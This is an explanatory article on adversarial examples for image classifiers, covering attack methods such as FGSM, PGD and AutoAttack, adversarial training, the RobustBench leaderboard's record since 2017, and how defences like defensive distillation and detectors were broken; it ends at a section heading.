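# Why the robustness of image classifiers to adversarial examples has improved slowly

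## What are adversarial examples, and how is robustness to them measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the numbers in those layers, called weights. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered on purpose, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network recognises a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a person.

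*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for such tests by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After an attack, it labels none of them correctly, while the best network listed still labels 73.71% correctly. These percentages mean little unless one knows what the attacker may change, how hard the attacker tried, and which networks the leaderboard accepts.

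### Two papers from 2013

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues began with computer security, where spammers and malware writers edit their messages and files to get past filters. They trained classifiers to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. A simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal often corrupts the file. The attacker changed the file in the direction that lowered the classifier's "malicious" score fastest (gradient descent), reducing the total change to a fixed limit whenever it went over. Linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, let almost every malicious file through after 5 to 10 additions. The same method changed a handwritten "3" until the classifier read it as a "7", although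 the result barely resembled a 7.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choice, and found one for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet, an influential early deep network, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of under 1% of the brightness range.

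"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports two results that matter more than its images misclassified as ostriches. First, a small network for handwritten digits misclassified every training image after tailored distortions averaging 0.058 of the brightness range, but none after random noise of size 0.1. The direction of a change therefore matters more than its size. Second, examples built against one network often fooled others, including networks trained on a separate half of the data, which makes it hard to attribute the errors to a quirk of one training run.

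### The definition, and what 8/255 means

A classifier computes a score g_k(x) for each class k and returns the class with the highest score. Take an image x whose correct class is c, and which the classifier labels correctly. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an image z is an adversarial example for x if

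$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

An image z is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it incorrectly, its distance from the original image is within the perturbation budget ε, and all its pixel values are in the permitted range. Which images are within the budget depends on how distance is measured.

The usual choice is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The standard budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

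The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and its standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can use that budget to change one value by half the full range or every value by about 2.3 levels. Changing every value by the full L∞ budget gives an L2 norm of 1.74, far over the L2 limit. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a network can be robust under one and fail under the other.

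A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adopts Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the system works. Attacks made under this assumption are called white-box attacks, and they can use the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs.

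### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier with made-up weights shows how 8 levels per value can be enough. Suppose it computes the score w·x + b from the 3,072 pixel values, says "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and suppose every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01. To push the score up, the attacker raises each value whose weight is positive and lowers each value whose weight is negative, all by ε. This is the change ε·sign(w), and it moves the score by

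$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96 .$$

No single value contributes more than about 0.0003 to that total. If the changes stay the same size but their signs are chosen by coin flips, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by ε‖w‖₂ = (8/255) × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017. The aimed change moves the score about 55 times as far. An attacker can therefore easily change the classification of an image with a score of −0.5, while random noise of the same size almost never will.

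The factor of 55 is √3072, so it grows with the size of the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalises the argument. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can change by εmn, which grows with n while the largest change to any one pixel value stays at ε. The paper also tests this on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a much larger budget of 0.25.

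Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, since designers favour nearly linear components because they train easily. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this assumption and reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example is best taken as an intuition for why high-dimensional inputs help the attacker, not as an explanation of why trained networks have their particular weaknesses.

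### Two ways to find an adversarial example

Both standard attacks keep the network's weights θ fixed and adjust the image x to increase the loss L(θ, x, y), which training adjusts the weights to reduce. The loss measures the network's error. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes the gradient with respect to the pixels.

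The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Backpropagate to get the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
3. Add ε to every value with a positive slope and subtract ε from every value with a negative slope.
4. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

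Apart from the clipping, the result is x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). On a two-class linear classifier, this is the worst possible change within the L∞ budget, as in the example above. On a deep network it may not be the worst, because the slope of the loss may be different 8 levels away from x.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each one. (The name is slightly off, as the attacker climbs the loss.) In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs as follows:

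1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each value at the current image.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

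A common setting for PGD is ten steps with α = 2/255. The loss surface of a deep network has many separate peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks with very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but noted that a few isolated higher peaks could still exist.

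### Adversarial training in one formula

The most durable defence trains the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ to an image x with label y that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data distribution 𝒟. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this update when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the adversarial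 loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained with FGSM, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network trained this way overfits to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and has no robustness to PGD. But a strong inner attack takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one.

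### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Its true robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general algorithm for it is known.

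So researchers measure robustness by attacking the network. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, since a better attack might find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

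Stronger attacks lower the bound, as results for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network show. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but the same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Random testing is no substitute for a good attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in a billion.

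Biggio and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2013. Their neural networks seemed much harder to evade than their support vector machines because the networks' output was almost flat around many malicious files, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless files, the search continued and evasion became much more likely. Researchers now use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. The remedy is to test the defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically against it.

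Certified accuracy approaches from the other side. It is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the correct label, which makes it a lower bound. True robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two:

$$\text{certified} \;\leq\; \text{true robust} \;\leq\; \text{measured robust} \;\leq\; \text{clean}.$$

Croce and colleagues ranked networks by the upper bound on robustness because it is usually much tighter than the lower bound. The lower bound comes from proofs, which often understate robustness badly, especially for networks not trained for certification.

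### AutoAttack

A robustness score depends on the strength of the attack, so a fair comparison of defences needs the same attack on each. Before 2020, most researchers tested their own defences using PGD with settings they chose themselves. Croce and Hein identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common reasons PGD fails to find adversarial examples. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune.

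Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. The first step is 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted region. At scheduled checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, Auto-PGD halves the step to make the search more local and resumes from the best image found so far.

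The trouble with cross-entropy is subtler. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant is enough to bring this about, and it does not change a single label. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is immune to such rescaling:

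$$\text{DLR} = \frac{r - s}{t_1 - t_3}$$

Here s is the score of the correct class, r is the highest score among the other classes, and t₁ and t₃ are the highest and third-highest of all the class scores. The attacker tries to raise the ratio, which becomes positive once r exceeds s. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ratio, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) classified 81.30% of images correctly without an attack and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. When Auto-PGD used a targeted version of DLR instead, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

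Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong one. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random changes and uses the resulting scores to guide its search. It does not use gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by making them uninformative. The table gives the budget of each attack and the accuracy that Croce and Hein measured on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, whose clean accuracy was 87.14%.

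| Attack | Method | Effort per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, any wrong label | 100 iterations | 44.75% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Auto-PGD on DLR, one wrong label at a time | 100 iterations for each of 9 labels | 44.28% |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest change that crosses the boundary | 100 iterations for each of 9 labels | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | Random search on the output scores | 5,000 queries | 53.10% |
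| All four | An image counts as lost if any attack succeeds | | 44.04% |

On CIFAR-10, each image has only nine wrong labels, so the attacks target all of them, while on datasets with more classes they target the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. The combined figure is lower than any single attack's because the attacks succeed on partly different images. The gain is small on this network, but across all the deterministic networks in the study, the largest gap to the best attack was 89 percentage points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted APGD-DLR. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

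### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and runs the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. An automatic test is only informative about networks on which its attacks can work properly, so Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the input must in general not be zero. Some defences round pixel values to a few coarse levels, for instance, which leaves a gradient-based attack no direction to follow.
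- The same image must always produce the same output. Randomness inside a network makes its gradients noisy, and if the label can change from run to run, robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image, because backpropagating through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues justify the rules by arguing that the excluded kinds of defence often only hinder gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust. They make an exception for methods that come with a proof of robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since a randomised defence that worked would not appear on it. But they judged reliable numbers to be more important than including every kind of defence, and promised to relax the rules if a dependable standard test for the excluded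 types appears. That seems the right choice, because a weak attack can easily make a defence look more robust than it is.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of networks that obey the rules. It measured a robust accuracy of 18.50% for a network by Xiao and colleagues (2020), but running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered that to 7.40%. The first result was suspect because Square Attack, a black-box attack, had beaten the white-box attacks, which should not happen when gradients are informative. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. RobustBench's organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has reached for each network. To enter a new network, researchers need a public paper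 and must share the trained weights with the organisers, who rerun the test.

### The datasets and the networks

The leaderboard covers three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and CIFAR-100 has 100. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget has by far the most entries, and "robust accuracy" usually refers to that setting when none is specified.

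Most of the entries there are WideResNets, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) developed for ordinary image classification in *Wide Residual Networks*. A residual network consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, which makes it possible to train very deep networks. Earlier designs had up to a thousand thin layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis made the layers wider and found that a network with 28 wide layers was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than one with 1,001 thin layers. In the name WideResNet-28-10, 28 is the number of convolutional layers and 10 is how many times wider the layers in the blocks are than in the original thin design. The number of weights grows in proportion to the depth but with the square of the width. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million weights, and WideResNet-70-16, which is common near the top of the leaderboard, has 267 million.

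## How much has robust accuracy improved since 2017?

On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2017 to 74% in 2024. The table traces this record through RobustBench entries, starting with an undefended network. Each score is the lowest reported for that network, which for most entries is the AutoAttack result.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Training images from outside CIFAR-10 |
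|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 94.78% | WideResNet-28-10 | None |
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real photographs |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | RaWideResNet-70-16, a modified WideResNet | 50 million synthetic |
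| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The 2017 network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the 2024 network is from Bartoldson and colleagues. Some of these scores are lower than those in the original papers. For instance, Croce and colleagues record that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reported 58% robust accuracy for a network that scores only 53.42% under AutoAttack. A history based on the papers' own figures would overstate the starting accuracy and understate later progress.

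The record rose by about 22 points between 2017 and October 2020 (six or seven points a year) and by about 8 points in the nearly four years after that (about two points a year). Progress was also uneven. The March 2021 record of 66.56% stood for almost two years, until Wang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69%. Peng and colleagues (2023) then added 0.38 points with a modified network design.

Every record in the table after 2017 used training images from outside CIFAR-10, so the rise does not measure better defences alone. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) argues more generally that the leaderboard's entries differ so much in network, training effort and synthetic data that it is hard to tell what the training algorithm contributed.

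In April 2026, RobustBench still listed no robust accuracy above 73.71%, but it also listed no CIFAR-10 network published after 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust networks in this category, all dated between 2018 and 2024. The record is therefore flat at the end because there are no new entries, so it doesn't show whether research has stalled.

### Results from outside the leaderboard

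At least one later paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), reports a higher score. It replaced the usual WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small patches and combines information across all of them. The largest version, with 302 million weights, correctly classified 74.97% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack (74.94% in a more detailed table in the same paper), 1.26 points above the listed record. Its clean accuracy was 95.76%, about two points above the listed record holder's.

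The new design accounts for only part of this. Wu and colleagues used the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had generated. With those images and the same number of passes through the data, the transformer scored 72.17% and Wang and colleagues' largest WideResNet scored 70.69%. Training the transformer five times as long added the other 2.8 points. Bartoldson and colleagues had six times as many synthetic images, of better quality, and Wu and colleagues expect their transformer would gain from those too. They could not test this because the images were not public when they submitted the paper.

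The transformer's lead of 1.26 points depends on a score that Wu and colleagues measured themselves with AutoAttack. The network is not on the leaderboard, so the organisers have not rerun the test. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. In 2024, a network with an add-on called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the add-on lowered the score to 73.10%. The transformer has no such add-on. Its robustness comes from a standard form of adversarial training, and later attacks have changed the scores of networks trained this way very little. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, for example, a newer attack called MALT lowered the leading network's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. The transformer's score is therefore probably about as reliable as those in the table.

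All of these scores may still be somewhat too high. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that lets the image exceed the perturbation budget during the search, then brings it back within the limit. Across 105 robust networks, this attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack and needed far less computation. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so better attacks can only lower the scores. The real gain since 2017 could be a little larger or smaller than 30 points, depending on whether the older or newer networks lose more.

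Other recent defences have more modest aims than beating the overall record. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) tries to clean the attacked image before a classifier sees it. Under AutoAttack, its results are generally on par with the best methods that use no extra data, with an average improvement of 0.36% over the nearest competitor on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a less demanding test for this kind of defence because the cleaning step can interfere with the gradients the attack uses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to existing networks and tests it with FGSM, two lengths of PGD, the gradient attack C&W, and AutoAttack. For ResNet-18, a small network that was adversarially trained, accuracy under an ensemble of attacks improved by 4.99%. That is a large gain for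 an add-on, but the paper's networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, are much smaller than the record-holding ones.

### CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the L2 budget

The slowdown after 2020 varies between lists. The next table shows the earliest record, the record at the end of 2020, and the latest record for each of the other lists.

| Dataset and budget | Earliest record | End of 2020 | Latest record |
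|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 28.42% (2019) | 36.88% | 42.66% (2023) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 29.22% (2019) | 38.14% | 59.68% (December 2023) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 66.44% (2019) | 80.53% | 84.97% (2023) |

Progress on CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget also slowed after 2020, with robust accuracy rising 14 points by the end of that year and 4 since. On CIFAR-100 it rose 8 points and then 6 over the same periods. Wu and colleagues report higher scores on both, again from their own AutoAttack runs, with 86.06% for the L2 budget and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Even the best network on CIFAR-100 fails on more than half of the attacked images. CIFAR-100 is harder for ordinary networks too, because it has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

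The exception is ImageNet, where the record rose by 9 points up to the end of 2020 and by more than 21 in the next three years. Most of the later gain came in one step, from 47.60% in September 2022 to 59.56% in February 2023, when researchers trained a large transformer called Swin-L. A model with the same design holds the current record of 59.68%. The test uses 5,000 images, so the two scores differ by only six images, and the listed record has effectively not moved since early 2023.

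The surge probably came late partly because fewer people had worked on ImageNet. According to Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, most earlier work on adversarial training had concentrated on small datasets and variants of one older design, the ResNet. They trained ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with about 29 million weights, and reached 37.1% robust accuracy with a basic recipe. They then started from a network already trained on clean images, distorted the training images more heavily, trained for 300 passes instead of 50, and redesigned the first layers. These changes raised robust accuracy to 49.5% with a network of nearly the same size. None of them was a new kind of defence, and ordinary image classification had used most of them for years.

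The ImageNet list is also incomplete. It omits *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which studies adversarial training with far larger networks and datasets, so the highest listed score, 59.68%, may not be the best achieved. Comparing that score with CIFAR-10 results reveals little about which dataset is harder, because the perturbation limit for ImageNet is half as large.

### Two readings of the CIFAR-10 record

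The failure rate on attacked images has fallen by more than half in seven years, from 56% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 26% for Bartoldson and colleagues'. By this measure the improvement is substantial, so whether a 30-point gain is "little progress" depends partly on what one counts.

Some of those failures have nothing to do with the attacker, since a network that mislabels the clean image counts as failing too. Subtracting these gives a cleaner view of robustness itself:

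| | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 12.86% | 6.32% |
| Right at first, wrong after the attack | 43.10% | 19.97% |
| Right throughout | 44.04% | 73.71% |

In 2017, the attacker could overturn about half of the network's correct answers (43.10 of 87.14 percentage points). By 2024, that share had fallen to about a fifth (19.97 of 93.68 points).

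The remaining errors are a reason to view this progress less favourably. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures from 2009 that Bartoldson and colleagues call a "toy" dataset, and the attacker may make only small changes to each image, which are usually hard to see. Even so, the best listed network gets 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under attack, including 1,997 that it labelled correctly before the attack. A security system that an attacker could defeat this way one time in five would offer little protection. The results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that CIFAR-10 would be a warm-up for harder problems.

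The slowdown also shows up in the failure rate, which fell by 39% between 2017 and October 2020 and by 23% in the longer period from then to 2024. Over the whole seven years, the average pace was enough to halve the failure rate about every six and a half years. If that pace continued, the failure rate under attack would take about 13 more years to fall to 6.32%, the same network's error rate without an attack. This illustrates the speed of improvement and is not a forecast, and the recent pace has been slower than the average.

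Both readings are based on the same numbers, and the first is right that adversarial training has improved a great deal. But the second is closer to what people usually mean by slow progress, which is that an apparently simple problem remains far from solved after years of work. A comparison with progress elsewhere over the same period also supports the second reading.

### Clean accuracy and image generation

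Ordinary classification is the closest comparison, since it uses the same images and much the same networks. According to Bunzel, the WideResNet-28-10 of 2016 had a clean accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10, and by 2019 the best network, BiT-L, had reached 99.37%. The error rate fell from 4.0% to 0.63%, a reduction of 84% in three years. The robust error rate took seven years to fall by 53%, from a much higher starting point. In 2019, when clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost at its maximum, the highest robust accuracy was below 60%.

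On ImageNet, the best clean accuracy reached 91.0% in 2022, according to Bunzel, while the best listed robust accuracy that year was 47.60%. The gap has since narrowed from about 43 points to about 31, only because the best robust accuracy rose sharply in 2023. The robust networks also have much lower clean accuracy, with 78.62% for the one that holds the ImageNet record for robust accuracy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to robust accuracy. BiT-L was trained on hundreds of millions of other photographs before CIFAR-10, and a team with a fixed budget can do much less adversarial training than ordinary training. More importantly, robust accuracy is measured on the worst images an attacker can find rather than typical ones, so there was never a good reason to expect it to rise at the same rate as clean accuracy. Still, a difference this large needs an explanation, and the difficulty of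 the original images can't be the only reason, because networks classify nearly all of them correctly when there is no attacker.

A second comparison is with image generation. In *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to other researchers in the field, Carlini (2019) compared the first generative adversarial networks, from 2014, with a much improved version from 2017. These systems learn to produce pictures by training two networks against each other. He then compared Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper on adversarial examples with a paper from 2019. He said the six years of progress on adversarial examples looked "less impressive" than the three years of progress in image generation.

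This comparison was of showpieces rather than scores, and it came in the year of the largest single advance in the CIFAR-10 record in the table. Later events have mostly supported it, however. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of generated images, compares their statistics with those of real images, and lower values are better. The best generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has an FID of 1.65. Another of their generators has an FID of 35.54 after 5 steps and 1.82 after 20. Generators are now good enough that robustness research depends on them. All ten of the highest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard learned from synthetic images or build on networks that did. Part of the recent progress in robustness therefore comes from better image generation, which has improved the training data.

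Image generation also has an easier standard to meet. People judge a generator by its typical pictures and can throw away the bad ones, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A generator that produced a flawed picture one time in four would be quite usable, but state-of-the-art classifiers fail that often under attack, and the problem is considered unsolved.

Carlini argued for judging the field by how much researchers learned from each defence, rather than by how much robustness they gained. He reviewed prominent defences from 2016 to 2018, nearly all of which other researchers had since broken, at least in part, and thought the field had learned a lot, though less than he had hoped. What researchers learned can't be tabulated like accuracy, but his standard made good sense in 2019, when a new defence's reported accuracy was often a poor guide to how well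 it would withstand the next attack.

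## Why did most proposed defences fail under stronger attacks?

Most proposed defences have failed in much the same way, from the first well-known one in 2015 to several in the 2020s. A paper reports high robustness, somebody designs an attack for that defence, and most of the robustness disappears. Usually the defence had only made adversarial examples harder for the standard attacks to find.

### Defensive distillation

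Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a change to training that seemed to solve most of the problem. It concerns the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the class scores z (called logits) into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation works as follows:

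1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, so that the label for a handwritten 7 might become "80% seven, 20% one".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these softer labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify images.

Distillation cut the success rate of an attack that alters a small number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues explained that distillation had smoothed the network, shrinking the gradients attackers use by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

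Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that a scaling effect was responsible. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and step 4 then removes the division. If an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the wrong class's, the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.7%, which leaves a usable gradient. Making the logits 100 times larger raises that gap to 500 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer rounds this to zero, along with the gradient, although the boundary between the classes hasn't moved.

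Dividing the logits by T again before computing gradients fixed the problem. With that and two other small changes, the pixel-altering attack made the distilled network give the attacker's chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an undefended network, so distillation had not made the network any safer.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also by Carlini and Wagner, followed with a more general attack. To make a network assign label t to an image x, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

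$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls until the logit for t leads all the others by a margin κ, and the attacker tries different values of c to balance the two terms. Because f uses logits instead of probabilities, its gradient does not vanish when the network is very confident. The attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although distillation raised the average L2 change needed for a random target on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the older attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%, but temperature had almost no relation to the size of the change the new attack needed.

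### Detectors that worked until the attacker knew about them

Some defences tried to detect and reject attacked images rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first attacked the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and then designed an attack to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table shows five of the ten. These papers measured detection rates and the size of the change to the image, so there are no robust accuracies to compare.

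| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Average L2 change needed, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | Caught 98.5% of attacks | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network reading the inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs (MNIST) | Caught the attack | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies (CIFAR-10) | Caught 95% | About five times larger, at 1.1 |
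| Blurring the image (MNIST) | Undid 80% of attacks | No increase |

The second detector had caught 99% of adversarial images made with simpler methods such as FGSM. It did worse against an attack that was not designed to evade it, which shows that the 99% figure depended heavily on the choice of attack.

An attacker needs little ingenuity to evade a separate detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single network with one extra class, which scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image. They then ran their usual attack on this network, targeting one of the ordinary classes. When the attack succeeds, the image fools the classifier and the detector doesn't flag it.

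The detector based on randomised copies of the network was harder to evade. It makes the copies with dropout, which switches off random units, and rejects images on which the copies disagree. The combined-network attack failed because gradient descent could not minimise its loss well, and the detector still caught 60% of attacked images. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a useful defence. When Carlini and Wagner averaged the loss over several fixed copies, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, because evading it required a much larger change to the image, although on CIFAR-10 that change was still invisible.

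Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. It looked for unusual values in the image components that vary least among natural images. On MNIST, these components mostly describe pixels at the border, which are almost always black in real digits and which the attacks happened to brighten slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared there.

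### Three ways to spoil a gradient

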